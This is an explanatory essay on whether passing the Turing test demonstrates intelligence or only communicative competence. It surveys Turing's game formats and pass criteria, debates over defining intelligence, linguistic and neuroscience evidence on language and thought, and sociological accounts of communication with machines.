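# Does passing the Turing test show intelligence or only the ability to communicate?

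## What Turing proposed and what counts as passing

In the Turing test, an interrogator communicating only by text tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. A machine does well if interrogators often take it for the human. People have disagreed ever since about whether such a machine would be intelligent or would have shown only that it can take part in communication, or perhaps just that it can resemble a person for the length of a chat. Much of the argument depends on the test's rules, which are less settled than one might expect for such a famous test.

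### The game of 1950

Turing's "imitation game" starts with three human players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), of either sex, who sits in a separate room. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y, and must finally say which is the man and which is the woman. To keep their voices from giving the answer away, their replies are typewritten, ideally sent over a teleprinter (a typewriter that sends its text down a wire), or repeated by a go-between. The man tries to make the interrogator identify them wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he may reply that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can also insist that she is the woman, but the man can make the same claim.

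Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the hidden players, whom Turing called "witnesses". They may brag about their charms or strength, but nobody can demand a demonstration. Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, and saw no reason to penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest. The interrogator can ask written questions about almost any subject. Turing's examples include a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds before giving the sum as 105621, which is 100 too low, whereas an instant, correct answer would have suggested a machine.

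Turing's article leaves some doubt about whom the machine is supposed to imitate. Some pages after first posing his question, Turing restated it with a man as B and no woman. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of A and B in the article: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man. A literal reader could conclude that the machine has to pass for a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to the article, finds this unlikely, since Turing later spoke of a machine pretending to be a man and of a machine imitating a brain. Copeland does think the game between the man and the woman matters, because it sets the score the machine has to match. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman offer a related explanation in *Turing Test*, their survey of the first fifty years of debate. Because the man and the machine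 are both impostors, comparing how well they pretend is fairer than comparing an impostor with a woman who is being herself. This seems the best account of the game's odd design, and it explains why Turing wrote "as often".

### Two witnesses or one

Most later writers leave gender out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sets out the version that is now standard. The interrogator questions one person and one machine, knowing that there is one of each, and has to say which is which. The machine's task is to mislead the interrogator, and the person's is to help.

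Turing changed the format in January 1952, in the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952) with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, a jury replaces the lone interrogator and faces a single hidden witness. Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness really is a man. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Including real men discourages jurors from answering "machine" every time without thinking. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, notes that Turing saw this as a danger because jurors might dread the embarrassment of falling for a machine. Turing allowed any question, and he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About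 the Imitation Game*.

Turing's earliest idea was the version with a single hidden opponent. In a 1948 report, which Proudfoot quotes at length in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he described a chess experiment with two poor players and an operator who works through a chess program with pencil and paper. One player receives moves from another room and does not know whether they come from the other player or the program. Turing wrote that he had done something of the kind. In *Turing's First Imitation Game*, Temtsin (2026) infers from the choice of chess that a machine in the conversational game does not need a perfect reply every time, since a chess player can make imperfect moves and still be competent, or even win.

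The meaning of a score depends on whether the interrogator has one witness or two. An interrogator who compares a person with a machine and cannot tell them apart will be right half the time, however suspicious he or she is. A test with a single witness has no such fixed baseline, so the machine's score has to be compared with the score real people get. Suppose jurors call a machine human in 40 per cent of sessions. If they call real people human in 90 per cent, the machine did badly, but if they are so wary that they call real people human in only 45 per cent, it did nearly as well as a person. Saygin and colleagues think being able to compare witnesses is sure to affect the verdict, but they leave open whether it makes the machine's task harder or easier. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that Turing gave no further detail about the jury version.

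### A replacement for "Can machines think?"

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Settling it by how people use the words "machine" and "think" would mean relying on an opinion poll, which he found absurd. Ordinary usage was also against him. Gonçalves quotes a dictionary of the period in which a machine is the opposite of a being with life, consciousness and will. So Turing asked instead whether there are imaginable digital computers which would do well in the imitation game. Because the question is about "imaginable" computers, the poor performance of any computer of 1950 would not count against him.

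Asking whether a machine can think seems different from asking whether it can win a parlour game. Turing wrote that "opinions will differ" on whether it was appropriate to replace the first question with the second, so he kept the first in view. On the radio in 1952, he granted that the two were not the same but called the second near enough for the purpose. People still disagree about what "near enough" means here, and explaining the disagreement requires three terms.

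A sufficient condition guarantees the thing in question. In Copeland's example, breathing spontaneously is sufficient for being alive. A necessary condition is one that the thing requires. Spontaneous breathing is not necessary for being alive, because a patient on a ventilator is alive too. A ticket is necessary for winning a raffle but not sufficient, because most people with tickets win nothing. Defeasible evidence makes a conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it, and later evidence can outweigh it. For example, a wet pavement in the morning is good evidence of rain in the night, until one learns that street cleaners came through.

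Proudfoot and Copeland read Turing as saying that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, because he allowed in 1950 that a machine might think in an unhuman way and do badly in the test, and said in 1952 that he did not want to define thinking. Many commentators have instead taken him to be defining intelligence, which would make passing both necessary and sufficient.

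The philosopher James Moor proposed something more modest in 1976. As Saygin and colleagues report his account, the game is a way of collecting inductive evidence, from which people generalise beyond what they have observed. He thought it a good way because an interrogator can probe, directly or indirectly, nearly every activity that would count as evidence of thinking, and because the probing is severe enough that skill at one task is not enough to pass. But the inference from passing to thinking stays open to revision. One may withdraw it if the machine plays later games badly or if someone opens it up and finds an unsuitable mechanism. Moor called passing "sufficient", by which he meant sufficient evidence to justify the inference, not a guarantee. A single possible machine that passes without thinking would refute the claim that passing guarantees thinking, but it does much less to weaken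 passing as evidence, just as wet pavements are still a sign of rain even though street cleaners also wet them.

Proudfoot objects that Turing cannot have meant the game as evidence of intelligence. In his 1948 report he called intelligence an "emotional concept", one whose application depends as much on the observer's state of mind and training as on the object. If that is right, there is no hidden fact about the machine for the game to be evidence of. On Proudfoot's own reading, a machine thinks if people in the game respond to it as a thinking thing. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. The 1948 text gives real support to Proudfoot's account of what Turing believed. Moor's reading gives the least demanding reason to take the test seriously, since one can accept it without first deciding what intelligence is. But, as Proudfoot says, one then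 learns very little about what intelligence is.

### The forecast and the pass mark

The best-known figures for the test come from a prediction in Turing's article. He expected that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would be good enough at the game that "an average interrogator", given five minutes for questions, would identify the players correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. The interrogator would then be wrong at least three times in ten. If the witnesses were indistinguishable, the interrogator would be wrong five times in ten, so a machine could fulfil the prediction and still be some way short of a perfect imitation. In 1952, when Newman raised the case of a game with "no questions barred", Turing estimated that success would take at least a hundred years.

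The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates Turing's prediction from the rules of his test, which several accounts have conflated. It treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as fixed in the prediction but adjustable in the test. Moor also separated the two in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001). He judged from the results of a contest held in 2000 that the 70 per cent prediction had failed, but he still defended the test.

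A machine passes when, over many trials, interrogators take it for the human as often as some stated criterion requires. Proudfoot describes three criteria in use. The first adopts the forecast's figure, so the machine passes if interrogators identify it correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. The second requires the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. The third, which is closest to Turing's wording, compares the interrogator's errors with those in the game between the man and the woman. Suppose interrogators identify the machine correctly in 65 games out of 100, so it fools them in 35. It passes by the first criterion and fails by the second. By the third, it passes if men posing as women fool interrogators in 30 games out of 100, and fails if they do so in 40. The second criterion is oddly strict in the two-witness game, because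 a flawless imitation would only reach chance. To pass, the machine would have to be taken for the human more often than the actual human is.

Turing left the test's other conditions just as loose. He never fixed a duration or said there had to be one. In a five-minute test, an interrogator has about two and a half minutes for each of two witnesses, but all five for a single witness. Turing wanted interrogators who were "average" and who "should not be expert about machines", which helps the machine because a specialist knows where programs tend to go wrong.

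Turing also didn't specify a number of trials, and a small number can give misleading results. A program that fools one interrogator in ten on average will, by luck, fool three or more out of ten about 7 per cent of the time. If ten such programs enter a contest, each with ten interrogators, the odds are roughly even that at least one reaches the 30 per cent mark.

Critics have faulted Turing for leaving the test's conditions open. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, lists the number of observers, their qualifications, and the length of the test among the things he didn't specify. Gonçalves replies that Turing was conducting a thought experiment and varied the conditions on purpose. Turing's friend and student Robin Gandy, whom Gonçalves quotes in *Can machines think?*, gives this reading some support. Gandy thought Turing's article was meant more as propaganda than as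 philosophy, and recalled Turing reading parts of it aloud with a giggle.

Gonçalves goes further, arguing that a machine specially prepared for the game is not a valid player, so nobody has ever run a real Turing test. He relies on a lecture of about 1951, in which Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences to produce a structure planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". This is hard to reconcile with the tricks Turing allowed in a radio broadcast soon afterwards, unless he meant to forbid coaching beforehand but permit bluffing during the game. In any case, reading the test as a thought experiment does not help someone who claims that an actual system has passed. Readers learn very little from such a claim unless they know the format, the time limit, how the interrogators were chosen, the number of games and the pass mark.

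### A good test and a passable one

Debates about the Turing test often conflate two claims. The first is that passing would guarantee intelligence, or at least be strong evidence of it. The second is that a computer could pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls questions of the first kind conceptual and questions of the second kind empirical. Repeated games cannot settle the first, nor can analysis of the word "thinking" settle the second. Turing believed both claims. His replacement question is only about the second, so using its answer to answer "Can machines think?" requires the first as well.

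A critic can doubt that the Turing test shows intelligence without doubting that a machine could pass it, and the reverse is also possible. The survey by Saygin and colleagues includes an early critic of each kind. Keith Gunderson argued in 1964 that a machine might succeed at the game without using intelligence. Richard Purtill, in 1971, thought a computer that could play the game was science fiction, and promised to eat his computer library if anyone had a notion of the principles on which to build one.

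When a machine passes, someone who trusts the test will conclude that the machine thinks, while someone already sure that it does not think will conclude that the test is bad. Proudfoot reports that some developers who announced a pass declared that their machines could really think, while others declared that the test was broken. To choose between these conclusions, we need a reason other than the score to think that conversation does or does not require intelligence.

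## Intelligence, communicative competence and humanlikeness

Interrogators could take a machine for a person because it is intelligent, because it communicates well, or because it resembles a person. Intelligence here means, roughly, the ability to solve many kinds of problem. Communicative competence is the ability to say things that fit the conversation so far, the situation and the partner. Humanlikeness is resemblance to a typical person in style, knowledge and faults, whether or not these reflect intelligence. Most people have all three, so how someone talks is usually a decent guide to how well they think. This guide sometimes fails for people, and it is much less clear that it works for machines.

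### Intelligence as success in many environments

One of the more precise definitions comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*. They define "universal intelligence" as the ability of an agent (a person, an animal or a program) to perform well in a very wide range of environments. An environment is anything that the agent can act on and that returns observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a job. In symbols:

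Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits about a millionth. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and this weighting rewards agents that do.

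Conversation with a suspicious stranger is only one of these environments. A machine that did well only in that one would get a low score. So by this definition, passing the Turing test is good evidence of intelligence only if the abilities needed to pass carry over to other tasks.

The definition uses K, which no program can calculate for every environment, so a practical test needs a substitute. The definition also puts no restrictions on how the agent works inside, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks intelligence depends on how an answer is produced.

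No definition of intelligence is accepted by everyone. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, cites the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1927 complaint that the word had so many meanings that it finally had none. Psychologists have since proposed several incompatible definitions. Pantsar follows the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in calling intelligence a "suitcase word", a term that holds many meanings, and would let the experts in each field judge intelligence in that field. Legg and Hutter point out that machines may have sensors, bodies and surroundings nothing like ours, which makes agreement harder still. The standards also change. People thought chess required intelligence until programs played it well, and Pantsar thinks the same happened with Go, translation and image recognition.

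Using IQ tests instead does not help much. Their designers assume that the test-taker has more than a set of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions, which is safe to assume of a person but not of a program. Pantsar mentions a version of ChatGPT that scored 155 on a verbal IQ test but often failed at simple reasoning. That version is long out of date, but the assumption is no safer for newer versions.

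### Communicative competence and Grice's maxims

The American linguist and anthropologist Dell Hymes popularized the term "communicative competence" in the 1960s and 1970s. He was responding to Noam Chomsky, who had used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of grammar. Someone who could produce every grammatical sentence of a language but knew nothing else about using it would not know when to speak, when to keep quiet, or what to say to whom. Hymes therefore counted the ability to judge what is appropriate as part of competence. For example, "What did you earn last year?" is grammatical and a normal question from an accountant, but rude from a stranger on a train.

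The philosopher Paul Grice gave a more detailed account in 1975. He thought that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, in the sense of contributing what the exchange requires at that point. He divided this expectation into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
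- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

People regularly break the maxims of conversation, often on purpose. If someone asks whether Tom is a good cook and is told that he owns lovely plates, the reply seems irrelevant. But the listener assumes that the speaker is cooperating and infers that Tom's food is bad. Listeners may make the same assumption about a chatbot and find meaning in its irrelevant replies. An interrogator who is trying to detect a machine is likely to be less charitable.

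Saygın (1999), in *Turing Test and Conversation*, studied how computers' breaches of Grice's maxims related to their success in passing for human, using one questionnaire about the maxims and another about the Turing test for each conversation. Saygin and Cicekli (2002), in *Pragmatics in human-computer conversation*, drew on conversations from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which chatbots took Turing tests. How human a chatbot seemed depended partly on which maxims it broke, and they concluded that the greatest challenge was to get computers to cooperate in Grice's sense. In later experiments with online conversations, irrelevant replies had the strongest effect, slowing people's responses and making the partner seem less human. Giving too little information or breaking a maxim of manner had a weaker effect, and only on male participants.

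These results suggest that people treat communicative competence as a sign of being human. They are weak evidence about current systems, because the chatbots of the 1990s lost track of the conversation far more often than today's do. People also break the maxims, so a partner who never did might seem oddly mechanical. Communication also involves more than following the maxims. Sociologists, for instance, stress "double contingency", in which each partner's choices depend on the other's, either could choose otherwise, and both know it.

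### When resembling a person means doing worse

Legg and Hutter describe a common criticism that the Turing test tests "humanness" instead of intelligence, because passing it requires such a detailed model of human knowledge and habits. A machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and may benefit from faking typing errors. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) describes Loebner Prize winners that sometimes mistyped a word, backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed.

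The same standard has counted against real people. Legg and Hutter mention a human whom judges took for a machine because, as one of them explained, no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Sugawara and Tsugita report that Loebner judges made the same mistake about a person who wrote long, informative, well-constructed paragraphs. An interrogator's verdict therefore can't serve as a simple scale of ability, because knowing more or writing better can make a witness seem less human.

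Some of what makes a witness humanlike does take ability. A machine has to know a great deal about people to guess what a typical person would know, find funny or get wrong. But this is knowledge about one species, and a being from elsewhere could be intelligent without it.

### A chess program and a foreigner

A chess program that beats every human player excels in one environment but can do nothing in almost all others, so it has little intelligence on Legg and Hutter's definition. Pantsar's approach is more favourable to the program, since he allows that a machine might have intelligence within a single field. The program has no communicative competence, however, and a Turing test would reveal its skill at chess only if the interrogator asked for a game.

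A foreigner who misses references to local television and football may still reason superbly. She may also communicate well, asking what a phrase means and noticing when her partner has misunderstood her. But she doesn't resemble a typical local person, so an interrogator who relies on local references would mark her down for something that has little to do with either intelligence or communication. In MIT's *Separating logic and language*, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko warns that the linguistic difficulties of non-native speakers don't indicate how smart or capable they are.

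The same sympathy for foreigners can help a weak machine. The designers of the chatbot Eugene Goostman presented it as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine. Pantsar explains that this made judges less likely to attribute its odd answers to a computer. Interrogators have to make allowances to avoid failing an intelligent foreigner, but the same allowances will excuse a bad program.

### Reasoning without language, and language without reasoning

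Evidence on whether language and reasoning are separable in people comes largely from aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke or other brain damage. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review many cases of people who have severe difficulty with both words and grammar but can still do mathematics, reason about causes, plan, and work out what another person believes. These people would quickly fail a Turing test because it is conducted through typed conversation.

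Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. Researchers find a person's "language network", the set of areas that respond when the person understands or produces sentences, and then test whether those areas also respond during other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the network responds little during arithmetic, formal logic, reading computer code and thinking about other people's thoughts, all of which engage other areas. Kean (2026) and other researchers at MIT combined both methods and found that distinct brain systems support language and logical reasoning.

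The brain's language network can be active during a nonverbal task without being necessary for it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* supports this with evidence that includes two people with extensive damage to the network. Scans show whether the network is active, not whether it is needed, so the patients matter more to the claim that people can think without language.

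Other patient studies point the opposite way. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without. The patients arranged pictures to form a story, a task that requires reasoning but no speech. Those with aphasia scored 34.8 per cent on average and the others 60.8 per cent. On a task that required less reasoning, spotting what was missing from a drawing, the scores were 49.0 and 68.5 per cent, and this gap was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the brain injury. They also tested a woman known as Chelsea, who was deaf from birth and was first exposed to language at 32. She did well on several visual tasks but badly on those that required reasoning.

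Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps through inner speech. Their figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. The patients with aphasia had brain injuries about four times as large as the comparison group's, a difference that is hard to correct for statistically. More of them were also significantly impaired on the drawing task (18.9 per cent) than on the story task (13.5 per cent), which would be unexpected if the damage were mainly to reasoning. A group average can't show that language is necessary for reasoning, because one person who reasons well with almost no language is enough to show that it isn't, at least for the kinds of reasoning tested and in an adult who once had language.

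*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that separate brain mechanisms for language and thought do not imply that the two develop separately in a child. A 2026 study of autistic children with little or no speech, *Brain function in language and associated networks*, goes further and finds no sign in them of the kind of thought that people ordinarily express in language. But autism affects much besides language, so the study does not isolate the effect of language. Fedorenko and colleagues reply to the developmental argument by pointing to deaf children who grow up for years with almost no language and still learn mathematics and causal reasoning, though with some delays. Language probably helps people think and learn most of what they think about, without being the medium in which they think.

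The reverse case, a fluent speaker who reasons badly, is a more serious problem for the Turing test. Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, whose language can be close to typical despite an intellectual disability, and people whose brain injuries have damaged their problem-solving but left their language apparently intact. An interrogator who chatted with such a person would correctly judge them human. A machine with the same profile might also pass, because poor reasoning doesn't count against being human.

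### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, apply this evidence to large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting what comes next. They distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, as in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb is plural although "cabinet", the noun nearest to it, is singular. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which draws on formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it changes, and social reasoning. It is therefore wider than communicative competence and overlaps with intelligence.

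They think the popularity of the Turing test has encouraged the fallacy that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. They also describe the opposite fallacy, that a system bad at thinking must be a bad model of language. As an example of form without function, they cite models that recognised the construction in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring from it that better syntax means better semantics.

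Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Later systems have made a good part of the judgment about functional competence out of date. The evidence on formal reasoning included that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but did not do well with three-digit ones, and that GPT-4 struggled with long numbers. Models now do research-level mathematics. Mahowald and colleagues also thought it vastly inefficient for a model to attend to every word of a book at once, but current models can take in whole books. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, credit the marked improvement in reasoning to intensive "post-training", the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. This fits Mahowald and colleagues' argument quite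 well, because they doubted that predicting words would be enough for functional competence but never said that models couldn't achieve it.

Their doubts about context and social reasoning have held up better, though the recent evidence is thin. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models still rely too much on the literal form of text and miss contextual cues that people use. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the model OLMo 2 through its training. The model exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a wide range of grammatical tests within 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief tasks, which ask what someone who missed an event will wrongly believe, and its performance on them remained erratic. This is good evidence that grammatical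 ability and reasoning about beliefs develop separately, but it doesn't show that the strongest current models lack either.

It is also unclear how far the human evidence applies to machines. Hanna and colleagues searched five language models for the "circuits", small parts of a network that suffice for a given task, behind five formal and five functional tasks. The formal circuits overlapped little with the functional ones, but they also overlapped little with each other, so the models had nothing like the brain's single language network. On another measure, formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, which suggests some separation. Patients with aphasia show that language and thought can separate in a human brain, but finding out whether they do in a particular machine requires testing that machine, and an interrogator who sticks to small talk will not learn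 much about this.

### What other tests would measure

The Turing test treats communicative competence as a single ability that a witness can show in one conversation and carry into any other. If Hymes was right, competence depends on who is talking, how well they know each other, who has more power and what the conversation is for. The Loebner contest was ambiguous on these points. It was meant to be a friendly chat between strangers of equal standing, but it was also an examination in which the judge controlled the conversation and tried to expose the machine. Answering a trick question as one would among friends may show good judgement in a chat but poor judgement in an examination. This ambiguity matters a lot if the aim is to measure conversational ability, though hardly at all if the aim is to keep machines out.

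The remedy is to specify which situation the test covers. Sugawara and Tsugita similarly propose that testers of language understanding should name the skills, tasks and conditions, and treat the result as evidence about those alone. Such a test might measure how well a machine calms an angry customer or explains a diagnosis. The result would be easier to interpret than a verdict of "human", but it would not show how the machine performs in other situations, and nobody could test them all.

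Another remedy is to test communication instead of imitation. A machine would have to achieve a goal by talking with people, such as negotiating a price or guiding someone through a repair. It could admit to being a machine, and it would not have to answer questions that depend on associations people absorb without noticing, such as which of two invented words would suit a breakfast cereal. The foreigner would do fine on this test. The test would measure communicative competence directly, and intelligence only as far as the goal required it. A machine with a polished script for selling insurance could also do well, so the goals would have to be varied and unfamiliar for success to be much evidence of intelligence.

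Pantsar objects mainly to the Turing test's reliance on deception. Many birds pretend to be injured to draw predators away, and biologists generally regard this as instinct, so the ability to deceive is poor evidence of intelligence. An intelligent machine might also be a bad liar. He instead proposes a "community-based intelligence test", in which an AI system joins an existing online community, for example of mathematicians, whose members don't know they are part of a test. It takes part like any new member, perhaps for a couple of years, writing and discussing proofs. Afterwards, the researchers ask the members which newcomer they think was the machine or, if it was the only newcomer, how intelligent they think each member is. The machine passes if the members fail to identify it, or rate it no lower than the others.

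Pantsar admits that this still involves some deception, because the machine needs a human-looking identity. But he distinguishes concealing what the machine is from designing its output to fool people. The machine's job is to do mathematics, and it would reveal that it was a computer if anyone asked, though he expects that nobody would think to. That assumption was more reasonable before people got used to AI-written text.

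The two ways of scoring the test also measure different things. Ratings of intelligence would measure how much experts value a member's contributions over a long period, which seems better than five minutes of chat for judging intelligence, at least in that field. Going undetected still measures humanlikeness. A machine that proved ten good theorems a day would be an extraordinary mathematician, but it would fail on this measure because its colleagues would soon realize it wasn't human.

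## The argument that the test checks a precondition of communication

The Turing test may already be a test of communication, whatever Turing intended. In *Dall'Intelligenza artificiale alla comunicazione artificiale* ("From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Communication"), the sociologist Elena Esposito (2021) finds it a very strange test because it measures how well a machine can act as a competent and informative partner in communication, not how intelligent it is. She accepts that algorithms pass it all the time, though by "pass" she means only that people book train tickets or play online games with bots without noticing. D'Ambrosio (2023), in *Intelligent or Communicative*, a review of Esposito's 2022 book on the subject, adds that the test establishes whether someone believes their partner is human, not whether the partner is intelligent.

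Neither of them sets out the argument in steps. The following reconstruction draws mainly on Esposito's work:

1. To communicate with something, one must be able to treat it as a partner whose replies respond to one's own and could have been different.
2. The Turing test checks whether an interrogator can treat a machine in this way.
3. A machine can meet this condition without thinking.

On this argument, a machine that passes the test has met a precondition of communication, and may or may not be intelligent. Meeting the precondition doesn't even guarantee that communication takes place. A telephone call needs a working line, for example, but testing the line doesn't show whether anyone will answer.

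### Luhmann's account of communication

Esposito's idea of communication comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998). In most theories of communication, the listener must end up with at least part of what the speaker had in mind, so nobody can communicate with a machine that has nothing in mind. Luhmann did not require thoughts to be shared. He held that society consists of communications, not individuals. According to the media researcher Jesper Tække, Luhmann compared explaining society through individuals to explaining houses through their bricks alone.

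Luhmann analysed communication into three "selections": information, utterance and understanding. The sociologist Sascha Dickel describes them as what someone says, how they say it, and the recognition that they have said something (Dickel (2021), in *Wenn die Technik sprechen lernt*, or "When Technology Learns to Speak"). Each selection could have turned out differently. Suppose a woman at the front door tells her husband that it is raining. The information is that it is raining, when it could have been snowing or dry. The utterance is her telling him, when she could have kept quiet or just handed him an umbrella. He understands, in Luhmann's sense, if he recognises that she is telling him about the rain. They have communicated even if he thinks she wants him to stay at home when she only wants him to wear a coat.

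On this account, the receiver completes the communication. An author can write books without communicating anything if nobody reads them. Communication can also happen when nobody meant to send a message. In *Artificial Communication*, Esposito (2017) gives the example of someone who waves a hand to chase away a fly, which an onlooker takes for a goodbye. She counts this as communication because the onlooker has understood something as a message and may act on it, for instance by getting back in touch. She says the same of a reader who mistakes a shopping list by the poet Eugenio Montale for a poem and publishes an article about it.

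People can learn from things without communicating with them, however. A geologist gets information from layers of rock without communicating with them, whereas students at the geologist's lecture do communicate with the geologist. A watch also provides information, but nobody gets angry with it for being late or wonders what it intends. Communication requires the receiver to take the information as something that a partner is conveying and could have conveyed differently, and the first premise is based on this requirement.

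In Luhmann's account, communication depends on people who think, because it can't happen unless somebody pays attention. But it doesn't consist of their thoughts, which remain private. Esposito (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, uses her own article as an example. It succeeds if each reader uses it to form their own thoughts, and nobody needs access to hers. She reasons that if the speaker's thoughts are never part of the communication, a partner that has no thoughts might be able to take part.

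### Double contingency and the card index

Something is contingent if it is possible but not necessary. Luhmann took the term "double contingency" from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons and made the concept more abstract. Two strangers are briefly stuck in double contingency when they meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side, each trying to allow for what the other will do. A nod or a greeting is usually enough to get them moving. For Luhmann, every communication begins from a situation of this kind.

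A machine seems a poor candidate for it, since a program follows instructions. Esposito cites the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's remark that when an ordinary machine becomes unpredictable, people assume it is broken rather than original. The designers of conversational programs want a machine whose replies are surprising but still suit the question. Esposito describes two ways a machine can achieve this without deciding anything for itself.

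In the simpler case, the machine reflects the user. Esposito draws on Sherry Turkle's research on robotic toys. Children have always treated dolls as if the dolls understood. A toy that reacts to the child makes this easier, but the meaning still comes from the child. Esposito compares the toy to a mirror, which lets people see themselves from a new angle but never does anything surprising by itself. She calls this reflection "virtual contingency".

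Luhmann's card index is a more elaborate example. He spent decades filling a wooden box with notes and linking them. When he looked something up, the links led him to combinations he had never written down, so he could get a surprising answer that had not existed before he asked. He described the box as a communication partner in a 1981 essay, translated as *Communications with Zettelkastens*, which Esposito calls partly a joke and partly a provocation. His serious argument is that information arises when a system compares a message with other possibilities. Two partners needn't make the same comparisons, and the surprise is even greater if they don't. Nobody would mistake the box for a person, and Esposito concludes that a user can communicate with a machine even if the machine doesn't communicate with the user. She suspects, though, that this worked only for Luhmann. Scholars who consult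 the box today communicate with him through it.

The other way, open to programs that learn from the web, is to reflect other people. Esposito's main example is PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine. It ranks a page by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are, without analysing what the page is about. The ranking thus reworks choices that millions of people made for their own reasons into an answer to a query that none of them had in mind. Esposito calls this "virtual double contingency". She calls the whole phenomenon "artificial communication", meaning communication that involves something built to act as a communication partner.

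In 2025, Esposito applied the idea to ChatGPT. People contribute to such a system by writing the text it learns from, tuning its behaviour, and giving feedback on its answers. But the system tailors its reply to the request, often in a form nobody has used before, so the user is communicating with the algorithm and not with the people who wrote the text it learned from. Until recently, only intelligent beings could give replies like these. Esposito thinks this is why people attribute intelligence to the system, and her explanation would apply equally to an interrogator in a Turing test.

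### Gunkel and Dickel on Turing's question

Gunkel (2012), in *Communication and Artificial Intelligence*, finds two steps in Turing's article. Turing made communication the deciding factor because nobody can look inside another mind, and the best one can do is observe something that people ordinarily regard as a product of thought. He also assumed that communication really is a product of intelligence, so anything that can converse as well as a person must be intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. Someone who accepts the precondition argument can agree with Turing that interrogators observe communication and not thought, but disagree with him about whether they may infer thought from communication.

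Gunkel doesn't take a side on this. He says that AI researchers still argue about whether conversation implies intelligence, but nobody disputes that machines communicate successfully with people in many settings. He criticizes his own field, communication studies, for having mostly treated the computer as a channel between people, like a telephone. In Turing's game, a machine carries the messages and may also be one of the players. He points out that the communication scholars Robert Cathcart and Gary Gumpert had distinguished communicating *through* a computer from communicating *with* one as early as 1985, but few of their colleagues pursued the second.

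Dickel, a sociologist at Mainz, also thinks that Turing turned the question of whether machines can think into one about whether they can communicate. An intelligence test would look for features of the program, whereas interrogators in a Turing test judge how well it does as a conversation partner. Dickel would rather use the test as a lesson about communication than as a blueprint for machine thought. It shows that people draw the line between human and machine during the conversation. It also shows how much depends on the medium, because the game works only if the witnesses are hidden and everyone writes. Interrogators rely on what their society regards as typical of people and of machines. If so, an unchanged program could pass one year and fail a few years later because people had learned what chatbots sound like.

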